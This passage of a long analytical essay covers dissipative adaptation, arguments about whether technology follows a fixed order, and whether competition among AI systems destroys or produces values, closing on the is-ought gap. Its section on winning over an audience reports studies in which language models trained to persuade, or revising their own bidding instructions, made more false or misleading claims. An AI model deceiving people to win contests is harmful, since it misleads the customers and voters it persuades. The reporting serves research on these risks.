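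The claim that nature favors dissipation comes from the third term, and it holds only if the other terms are equal. Suppose II dissipates 5 units more than III. That alone would make II about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as III. But if II is also harder to reach, so that its R is 8 units lower, the total is −3 and II is about a twentieth as likely as III. Fluctuations can also cancel the advantage. If dissipation varies between routes along a bell curve, Φ is half the variance, so an average dissipation of 10 with a variance of 20 gives an outcome no advantage. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) states explicitly that the more dissipative outcome is more likely *given* similar energy and accessibility.

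Perunov and colleagues construct an example in which the other terms are equal. A particle sits in the middle one of three hollows, with equal barriers on either side, and random jolts of heat occasionally knock it over one of them. An outside force moves the left-hand hollow and its barrier rapidly up and down together. The particle mostly jumps left when that barrier is low. The hollow beyond is low then too, so the particle drops into it and dissipates energy as heat. Getting back is no easier than before, because the hollow and the barrier move together. If the barriers are normally ten times the typical thermal energy, the particle will make these dissipative jumps to the left about 27 times as often as it jumps right.

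Such a tidy comparison is rarely possible for real matter. Perunov and colleagues admit that using the equation seems to require knowing the reversal probabilities, and that anyone who knew the rate of every possible change might as well simulate the system. These probabilities can also be extremely small. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017), a review, cites an estimate of e to the power of −10¹¹ for the probability that two bacteria will merge back into one within twenty minutes. When R is that large, a 1 percent error in it could outweigh a big difference in dissipation. The review adds that physicists have searched for some 75 years for a single quantity that would do for steadily driven systems everything that free energy does for systems at equilibrium, and that in general there isn't one.

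The theory also does not predict that things will use more and more energy. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes a simulated chemical mixture that absorbed a lot of energy on its way to states that absorbed less than its earlier ones. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a similar warning from England that the most likely result is sometimes a pile of broken shards rather than a vibrating goblet. A singer's note can make a glass absorb energy until it shatters, but the pieces absorb hardly any. Marsh also passes on a referee's objection. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its reverse, but this does not make it more likely than a different path from the same starting point, just as water rarely flowing back up a ditch does not show that most of the rain ended up there.

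### A tree, Mercury and the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies the equation to a tree enclosed with its soil by a barrier that only radiation can cross. Sunlight is the outside force. The leaves turn some of it into sugar, which the tree later burns, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the light would have warmed the soil directly, so dissipation is about equal either way. The other terms seem to make the tree less likely, because rotten wood is closer to equilibrium than living wood, and a seed that dies has gone through a simpler change than one that becomes a tree. The equation gives no reason to expect a tree there in the long run, and there probably won't be one, since this tree has no room for offspring.

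One reader objected that a tree dissipates more than bare ground, and that a healthy seed in good soil usually does grow. The first point depends on the color of the soil, and black paint might dissipate more than either. Another reader suggested drawing the boundary around a patch of air 100 meters up. Sunlight passes through that air, so anything there that caught the light would increase dissipation. Whether dissipation favors a tree therefore depends partly on where the boundary is drawn.

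Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square meter as Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit. Its radius is 0.38 of Earth's, which makes its area about 0.14 of Earth's, so in total it receives roughly two-thirds to one and a half times as much sunlight. It also reflects less of this light than Earth does. Mercury therefore turns at least a comparable amount of sunlight into heat, without any life. So a great deal of dissipation is not a sign of life, let alone of civilization. This does not refute England, whose equation compares two outcomes for one system rather than two planets. The difference between the planets lies in their chemistry and temperature, which affect C and R and which a biologist would have to study anyway.

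The universe as a whole does not meet the theory's assumptions, because no known source of energy outside it does work on it. Parts of it do, including Earth, which is driven by the sun and loses heat to space. But e/acc's argument depends on a tendency of the whole universe, where the ordinary second law applies and free energy runs down. People would also be a poor means of producing entropy, if that were the aim, because black holes contain vastly more of it than stars and planets do. A civilization using all the light of the Milky Way could produce less entropy in as long as the universe has existed than it would prevent by stopping two black holes from merging once.

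### Inventions that people made more than once

"Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and four astronomers observed sunspots in about 1611. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients and enough able people, an invention does not depend on a particular genius.

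The list is good evidence that the world would have calculus without Newton. It is weaker evidence that people invent whatever they can, because it leaves out everything that only one person found and everything that nobody has found yet.

In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price asked how much of this pattern could be luck. He used 264 multiple discoveries collected by the sociologist Robert Merton. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. The share of apples that exactly k men grab is about e⁻¹/k!, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k.

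| People who made the same discovery | Merton's collection | Expected from blind picking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is close except for discoveries that very many people made. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same kind of model to Ogburn and Thomas's list and to a larger one of his own. In Price's model, another 368 apples have one hand on them and 368 have none. So there could be a long list of simultaneous inventions even if more than a third of possible inventions went unmade at the time. If the men kept picking, fewer than 1 percent of the apples would be left after five rounds. The model is compatible with the view that people eventually find everything, but it doesn't fix the order in which they find it.

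### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They say people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses.

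They call this order the tech tree. The term is familiar from the computer game *Civilization*, whose designer put together his tree after only cursory research, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. Barnett and colleagues think the real tree is something people discover, and they give two kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous invention. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's view that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern and single ones need a special explanation. In Price's model, single discoveries outnumber multiple ones, 368 to 264, although Merton thought that in many apparently single discoveries, rival researchers had given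 up when they heard the news.

The second kind of evidence is that isolated societies resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been cut off from the Old World for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas can replace it. A better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Britain failed to stop the spread of its industrial machinery in the nineteenth century, and the United States failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. They conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming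 economic or military advantage.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to have this kind of advantage over AI that helps them. Somebody has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that full automation will come and that people can only choose whether to speed it up. They think people should, because it would bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

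This last step does not depend on inevitability. If the cures are a reason to hurry, the timing of automation matters, and someone who thinks ten more years would make automation much safer has the same kind of reason to slow it down. The two sides would have to compare the lives that earlier cures would save with the harm that more preparation would prevent, and the shape of the tech tree would not help them make that comparison.

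### Drago's and Kulveit's replies

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, calls the Mechanize view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before people were born who would be saved. *Technocalvinism* begins with the Aztecs. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use carts, although the Maya built wide, paved causeways, one of them over 60 miles long. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

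The wheel is a serious exception to the claim that technologies appear in a common order, since the Aztecs ran an empire without it, thousands of years after the Old World began using it. But both sides have chosen their examples selectively. A fairer comparison would list every technology each continent had by 1500, count how many were the same, and check whether they appeared in the same order.

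Drago also thinks that the founders of Mechanize change their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, but later say this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. If a technology's failure to appear shows that its advantage was not decisive, no evidence could count against the claim. Drago argues less convincingly that people who believed a future was inevitable would not bother to work for it. The founders say that they can hasten automation, and a company can profit from being first even if somebody else would have done the same later.

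His most important argument is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. There is a large market for AI that helps people do their jobs, but only while ordinary people have money to spend. If AI that replaces workers comes first, AI that helps them may lose its customers and never catch up. The stream would then have more than one valley to run into, and a small change early on could decide which one it takes. Drago's prediction about the market is speculative, but if he is right, a delay could change which kind of AI we end up with as well as when we get it.

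Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that the Mechanize argument ignores the possibility that humanity's ability to act together could change. He argues that people are not very coordinated today, so we would expect a history full of failed bans. He thinks the trend is toward more deliberate control, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He describes the present as a race in which some people are building tools for coordination and AI that gives people more power, while others are building technology that makes human labor worthless.

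This is a good reason not to treat past failures as proof that future attempts will fail. A river that nobody could dam in 1700 may have a dam today. But Kulveit's short reply includes no measurements of the trend, and Barnett and colleagues could answer that a government that coordinates its citizens well may use this ability to compete harder with others. For Kulveit to be right, coordination between rivals would have to improve faster than the rewards for refusing to cooperate grow.

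Ilija Lichkovski emphasizes chance instead. *Human agency at stake* summarizes his reply as saying that a few events have far larger effects than the rest, so histories diverge over time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Had he and his superiors believed it, there might have been a nuclear war. Even if inventions come in a fixed order, such a war could have killed the people who would have made the later ones.

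### Cloning, nuclear weapons and solar power

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case of a technology that people have refused. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts to clone an adult. Laboratories have since cloned many other mammals, including monkeys, and companies will clone a customer's dog or horse. Dozens of countries forbid cloning a person, and nobody is known to have done it.

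Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, because the clones would have to grow up, and that people have had the technology for only about a generation. A simple calculation supports the second point. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that somebody would clone a person, the chance of thirty years without a clone would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. Thirty years without a clone is therefore little evidence that cloning will never happen rather than happen within a century or two. But if the chance were 10 percent a year, the chance of thirty years without a clone would be only about 4 percent. The case therefore counts heavily against the idea that a technology appears almost as soon as it is possible, but not against the idea that someone will clone a person eventually. Refusing to clone people was also easy, since most people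 who want children have other ways to have them.

The history of nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues consider the true test, supports their view less than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Treaties helped, and so did alliances, which let Germany and Japan rely on American weapons instead of building their own. This is no evidence that people can keep a powerful weapon from being invented, but they have had a large influence on how many countries hold nuclear weapons, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Even if the list of inventions were fixed, it would not determine how many countries hold a weapon or whether they use it.

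Drago's main example is renewable energy, which people redirected money toward long before it could compete with coal. (It now provides roughly a third of all electricity, though he says close to half.) Solar panels became cheap largely because people bought them. Each time the total number ever made doubled, the price fell by about 20 percent, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 percent. Governments that paid for expensive panels in the 2000s, Germany's above all, brought the price down sooner than private buyers would have.

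If solar panels had become cheap decades later, perhaps in 2050, the carbon dioxide from the extra coal would have stayed in the air for centuries. The timing therefore had lasting effects, even if a determinist can say that panels would have become cheap anyway. The price curve also gives some support to Drago's point about order. The technology people buy first becomes cheaper, which makes it easier to keep buying, so an early choice between two technologies can decide which one people end up using.

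### Evidence that could settle the question

The founders of Mechanize could make their claim testable by listing in advance the technologies they expect to give a quick, overwhelming advantage, and saying by what date somebody will have built each one. A missed date would count against their claim, and they could not explain it afterward by saying the advantage was small.

Historians could run a similar test on the past by comparing the date when each invention became feasible with the date when somebody made it. Barnett and colleagues do this for the AI model GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power to train it existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But they chose this example themselves, and the gap was much longer for some other inventions. The French doctor René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up sheets of paper, which a doctor could have done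 centuries earlier. A random sample of inventions would show how long the gap usually is. If most gaps were short, even for inventions that the authorities opposed, that would support Mechanize's view. To find out whether order matters, historians would also have to check whether regions that began with different technologies ended up with the same ones.

Neither test covers the case that matters most for AI, in which rivals agree to give up a technology that each believes would put it far ahead. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which looked like such an agreement, but secretly expanded its weapons program. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them, but it may not have thought it was giving up much, because it still had nuclear weapons. A better test would need a technology with no such substitute and inspectors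 who could detect violations.

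## Whether competition destroys or produces what people value

If rivals cannot agree to give up a powerful technology, they will go on competing, perhaps through AI systems that act for them. Scott Alexander feared that such competition would eventually destroy everything people care about. Two speakers took up this concern in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in "Can goodness compete?", a talk he gave in San Francisco in July, whether good values put those who hold them at a disadvantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued at a workshop in San Diego in December that competition had produced kindness, fairness and curiosity.

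### Copying the winner

Carlsmith distinguishes people's work from their values. A mother who hires a guard to protect her children doesn't guard them herself, but the guard's work serves her values. Carlsmith expects that AI will eventually do almost every job better than people can, so people will not be able to compete as workers. But capable AI systems could still compete on behalf of people's values. That requires alignment, and Carlsmith asks what could still go wrong after someone had achieved it.

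One danger is a contest that everyone would rather avoid. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, just as Alexander's fish farmers would all prefer a clean lake. Since everyone loses, everyone has a reason to make an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to keep. He is more worried about contests in which bad values give their holders an advantage, because the winners would have no reason to agree to anything. He thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish these two dangers clearly enough.

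According to a standard argument, good values need not be a disadvantage in competition. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Mathematicians call this strategy-stealing, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the term. Suppose one AI's goal is to make people happy and its rival's goal is to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories and protection from attack, so the first can do whatever the second does and use its resources for happiness only at the end.

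The same reply applies to the two families in the example about Land's view of capital. The family that saved less could have reinvested everything for a century and then enjoyed a fortune as large as the other's. But the family members who lived during that century would have enjoyed none of it, and children brought up to save might never want to stop.

A lasting reduction in a group's growth rate eventually shrinks its share of resources much more than a delay does. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, which grow by 5 percent a year. If one group spends the first ten years thinking about what it wants before it begins to grow, it will have about 38 percent of the total from then on. If it starts at once but its scruples lower its growth to 4.9 percent, it will have 48 percent after a century, 28 percent after a thousand years and less than 1 percent after five thousand. Nothing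 grows that fast for so long, and the shares would settle once there was nothing left to claim.

Carlsmith's main example of a lasting handicap is competition with what he calls locusts, agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, could not copy this without destroying what she was competing for. She could not bargain with the locusts either, because they have no wish to stop wasting galaxies, as even a paperclip maker would.

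Strategy-stealing can also fail in ways closer to ordinary life. A person who refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny. Anyone who cares about people has to protect their fragile bodies. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An agent that does not care what its successors value can skip the work of checking them, and one that never stops to reflect may move faster.

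Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival makes his case easier. Among all possible value systems, some will surely have an advantage over any given one, but real competition may never produce them. It is also unclear how much locusts could take. If whoever reaches a region of space first can defend it with few resources, locusts would get only what nobody else had claimed.

He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. He has less hope for kindness to the weak, because the weak have little to offer in return. He concludes that people should probably prevent anyone from creating locusts, or at least limit their growth. He finds this frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not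 overthrow him.

### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge agrees that if one AI system gained all the power, everything would depend on its values, but his argument concerns a world of many AI systems, none dominant. Alexander expected competition in such a world to turn all the survivors into identical maximizers of their own growth. Millidge points out that plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time, in water that is much the same everywhere, and are still extremely diverse. When a species becomes common, other species can gain by specializing in eating or infecting it, which helps its rarer rivals. An organism also has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything.

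Kindness is different from diversity, and Millidge explains it in three steps. Individuals who form a group can defeat those who fight alone. The group then has to stop its members from taking the benefits without doing their share, and anger and envy help by leading people to punish cheats. But nobody has time to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, so people rely on shortcuts such as "do not steal", most of which they learn from their culture. Over the generations, people have restated these shortcuts in more general terms, such as justice and charity.

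Curiosity has a simpler explanation. An animal that explores may find food or shelter that a more cautious one misses.

Alexander counted spare resources among the things that protect people's values. Millidge thinks spare resources mostly allow random drift, which is close to Hanson's view of what has happened to modern norms.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when cooperation pays. Suppose two traders each earn 2 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single deal, cheating pays more whatever the other trader does. Now suppose that after each deal there is a chance δ of another one, and that an honest trader never again trusts anyone who has cheated her. Against such a trader, the expected earnings are

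always honest: 2/(1 − δ)

always cheating: 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty earns more than cheating when δ is above one half. At δ = 0.8, honesty earns 10 and cheating 7, while at δ = 0.2, honesty earns 2.5 and cheating 3.25.

This calculation explains why traders would behave honestly, but not why anyone would care about honesty for its own sake. Millidge attributes that to the shortcuts, so his argument depends on the shortcuts lasting even when a particular lie would benefit the trader.

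### Conditions that AI systems may not meet

Millidge does not claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions for them, and considers how AI systems might differ from people on each:

1. **Roughly equal power.** A coalition can restrain a bully only if the bully is weaker than everyone else combined. An AI system might become stronger than that, though being stronger than any single rival would not be enough.
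2. **Gains from trade.** People want many different things, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staplers would have much less to trade.
3. **Ways to prevent cheating.** Many human values exist to discourage cheating and deception. If AI systems could read each other's internal states, cheating might become impossible, and those values might disappear because nobody needed them.
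4. **Repeated dealings and reputations.** AI systems could do better than people here, since they may last longer and forget less.
5. **Communication.** They could do better here too, by passing on their internal states directly instead of putting them into words.
6. **Limited computing power.** An AI system that could calculate exactly when betrayal pays would not need a rule against it.

AI systems might also merge, leaving fewer separate agents to cooperate. Millidge compares this to single cells joining to form animals. In this analogy, a part that began to work for itself would be like a cancer.

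Better memory and communication should make cooperation easier, but perfect monitoring and vast computing power would remove the need for values that support it. AI systems could therefore cooperate much more than people do and still be less kind.

People may not meet the condition of equal power. Readers of Millidge's talk objected that the AI systems could build a high-trust society that excludes people. Humans cooperate extensively with each other, but this has not helped the animals they keep in factory farms. Millidge suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part. He also wants as many AI systems as possible to have decent values, since they could band together against the few that do not.

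### Winning over an audience

Researchers have begun to test what competition does to language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories, and were told to stay truthful. Another model played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

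The table gives the results for that version. A model that does no better than it did before training wins 50 percent of contests, and the gain is the number of percentage points above 50. The last two columns show how many messages contained misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
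|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate. In one pitch, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's sales training, for example, led to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

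Real people also preferred Llama's trained sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but disinformation in elections did not, on average.

Millidge could accept these results. The audience had no way to check a claim and never dealt with the same seller again, so the conditions he sets for honesty were not met.

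In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), clients could not check claims either. Six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, then reflected on the result and revised their own instructions. GPT-5, which had no instructions about deception, won 6 percent of contracts before the revision and 48 percent after it. The share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent. This is weak evidence that competition makes honest models deceptive, because GPT-5 had said something false in 94 percent of its bids even before the revision, and each model revised its instructions only once.

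### A loss that nobody selected

Competition can also destroy something useful even when losing it brings no advantage. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions. Each copy began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When one went bankrupt, a new copy replaced it, with a reworded version of a successful copy's instructions. None of the copies knew the payment rules, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

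In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so a copy had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. The early copies used about 309 tokens per answer, a rate that would have bankrupted them in the fifth round. By the end, the average was 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 10 percent.

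Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed copies at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. Although this change was not statistically significant, rewording alone may have improved the instructions somewhat. That could explain part of the rise in the first market, but it cannot explain the fall in the second.

Instructions that led to short answers spread for a reason that no copy of the model represented, much like one of Dennett's free-floating rationales. The wrong answers had no such rationale but spread with the short ones, because the model needs to write out the steps to multiply large numbers correctly. An empire's fasting customs might spread with its better steel in a similar way. People who pay for one thing may therefore lose another that they value just as much, even if no AI system is trying to cheat them.

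### When cooperation survives

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation could evolve. In each round of their game, an agent could give some of its resources to another, who received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richest 6 of the 12 agents survived, and 6 new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

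Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer in three runs out of five. In those runs, first-generation agents donated an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. Agents based on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs.

Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend their own resources to punish each other. This option helped Claude, which hardly ever used it, and harmed Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used it in 14 percent of encounters. So the ability to punish cheaters does not guarantee cooperation. It is also unclear how much of Claude's success came from selection, because its new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from.

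*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four games in which each player could gain at the others' expense. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the calculated results if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

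| Rules of the game | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no further rules | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated meetings with the same players | 59 | 99 |
| A mediator who can play on the players' behalf | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 | 100 |

Selection made the outcome worse when players met only once and much better under the other rules. It changed how common each model was, but not the models. When players met a new partner each time and could see only that partner's record, payoffs averaged 32 at best. People rely heavily on reputations when they deal with strangers, so poor results under this rule are a weakness for any society of such models.

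Large anonymous groups also do badly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played similar games. Each assistant followed either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy, and users tended to copy those who earned more. In larger groups, the population became mostly selfish and everyone earned little.

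In one of their games, each player could keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund that was doubled and divided equally. Everyone earned 2 units if all contributed and 1 if nobody did. A contributor got back half a unit of her own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players could not talk and saw only how many others had contributed, so they could not identify who had kept their unit.

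These results fit Millidge's conditions fairly well. Cooperation did best where agents met repeatedly or could bind each other, and worst where they were anonymous. But the experimenters set the rules, whereas in a real market somebody has to set up the mediators and enforce the contracts, and those who profit from anonymity may try to prevent that.

### Where Carlsmith and Millidge disagree

Although they reach different conclusions, Carlsmith and Millidge both think rivals can often avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. Their main factual disagreement is about agents that do not want to cooperate. Millidge expects the others to form a coalition against them, while Carlsmith thinks stopping locusts may require much stronger control. A coalition would have to notice the locusts while they were still weaker than everyone else combined.

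They also differ about what would count as success. One reader of Millidge's talk distinguishes caring about a friend from having learned that friendly behavior is useful. People often drop useful habits, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar. An AI system that cooperated only out of habit might betray its partners as soon as it noticed that betrayal benefited it more. Another reader points out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only corporations would be dead. A respondent who appears to be Millidge accepts that cooperation among AI systems need not include people or resemble what people consider good.

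Researchers could partly test Millidge's claim that competition turns useful behavior into values. They could let a population of AI agents compete for many generations under rules that reward honesty, and then remove the rules without warning. If the agents stayed honest for a while, that would support the claim. If they stopped at once, they had been honest only for the reward. In *CoopEval*, the models' explanations for cooperating usually appealed to self-interest, which suggests that they cooperated for the reward, but their instructions were to pursue their own points.

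Researchers could also add agents that have nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. If the population treated them well, that would be evidence against Carlsmith's fear that competition leaves no room for the weak. To test Millidge's confidence in coalitions, researchers could add agents that aim only at growth and see whether the others contain them without a central authority.

No experiment of this kind would show whether the agents are conscious. If they are not, they could keep every promise and look after the weakest among them without any of them benefiting.

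## Whether a purpose found in selection is anyone's value

If AI agents keep their promises because promise-keepers drove out their rivals, the trait has a rationale, but the agents may not value honesty. A similar doubt applies to the claim that humanity values growth, or survival, because selection favored it. Even if selection did favor it, that history cannot establish that anyone cares about it. To establish that, one would have to find people who do.

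### How a selected purpose can relate to a value

Sometimes no one values the purpose found in selection. Selection favored bodies and habits that spread genes, but hardly anyone wants to spread genes for its own sake. A man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, and few men donate at all.

More often, selection for one thing has led people to value something else. Parents who loved their children were more likely to have children who survived, so people now love their children. They do not love them as carriers of genes, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of theirs. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains such substitutes with an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal cannot learn to avoid a poison that kills it, but animals have evolved internal checks, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, that make them spit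 out a poisonous berry in time. Campbell called such a check a vicarious selector, because it does the work of natural selection in advance. A check can fail, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, and many more have evolved, from pain to shame. Heylighen stresses that nothing in the body combines them into a single score. A person therefore has many values, and none of them need be fitness. Heylighen still calls fitness the "fundamental value" of living things, which blurs the distinction between what selection favors and what an organism values, though his own account explains that distinction well.

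People may also come to endorse the selected purpose. Suppose a woman learns that her village's custom of sharing the catch has lasted because villages without it starved in bad years. If she thinks that is a good reason to share, the rationale has become her value too.

The value may even have come before the selection. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that in early human bands, coalitions of the majority made rules to protect their independence and common interests, and punished rule breakers. People with a conscience did better under such rules. If this is right, the purpose that shaped human conscience was never free-floating, because the rule makers had it in mind. Cofnas admits that all explanations of this kind are speculative.

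Many people may value growth without humanity as a whole valuing it. A world civilization lacks unity of purpose, and Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that humanity has no coherent objective at all. Suppose a third of the world ranks growth above leisure and leisure above large families, another third ranks leisure above large families and large families above growth, and the rest rank large families above growth and growth above leisure. Then two-thirds prefer growth to leisure, two-thirds prefer leisure to large families, and two-thirds prefer large families to growth. Majority voting therefore cannot determine what this world values most. Arrow proved that, given a few reasonable conditions, every method of combining rankings has some such defect. Methods that also count how strongly people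 feel can avoid this result, but they require a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

Sornette and colleagues allow one common objective, that humanity should persist. They call it a negative constraint because it rules out extinction but does not help anyone choose between growth and leisure.

### From "is favored" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The step is easy to miss in an argument like this one:

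1. Selection favored societies that grew.
2. Therefore people ought to make their society grow.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that people ought to do whatever selection favored. Few people would accept that premise if it were stated explicitly. Selection may have favored revenge killing in the clan whose rivals lost their land, and it certainly favored male lions that kill other males' cubs.

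A doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the universe has another purpose for the nitrogen in her body needs the same premise. A supporter of e/acc can answer that life is worth expanding, not leaving to nature, so the doctor should treat her because people are the ones who can take life to other planets. This is more sensible, but the conclusion now rests on the value of life and not on thermodynamics. It also gives the doctor little reason to treat her if she is 85 and won't help take life to other planets.

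G. E. Moore made a related point in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where one of his targets was Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics. If "good" simply meant "favored by selection", asking whether something that selection favored is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married. But the question is sensible, and the answer is sometimes no. Moore's argument has a well-known gap. It shows that the two expressions differ in meaning, but they could still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, and it is. Someone who thinks "good" and "favored by selection" refer to the same thing would still have to explain why the lions are not a counterexample.

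In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) also rejects the reasoning of Spencer's followers. He points out that if it is natural for the strong to defeat the weak, it is equally natural to die young and illiterate, without glasses or medicine. He accepts that natural selection "endorsed" certain features in the past, in his limited sense of the word, but thinks these endorsements may be irrelevant now that circumstances have changed.

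None of this makes evolution irrelevant to ethics. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Teehan and diCarlo, 2004) cites the example of Gould, who thought that evolutionary studies could at most describe the conditions behind certain morals. Curry goes further, pointing out that Hume himself regarded values as projections of human desires, and moral values as projections of desires for the common good. Biology can help explain why people have such desires, and Curry argues that no version of the supposed fallacy rules this out. Dennett's answer to where "ought" comes from, quoted in The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Daniel Dennett*, is that ethics must rest on an appreciation of human nature, including what a human being "might want to have or want to be".

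Hume's objection is compatible with both views. The fact that a child will go blind without vitamin A does not by itself imply that anyone should do anything, but if her father wants her to see, it gives him a good reason to buy carrots. In the same way, facts about selection can support conclusions about what to do when they bear on something that somebody cares about.

### Survival as a condition of valuing anything

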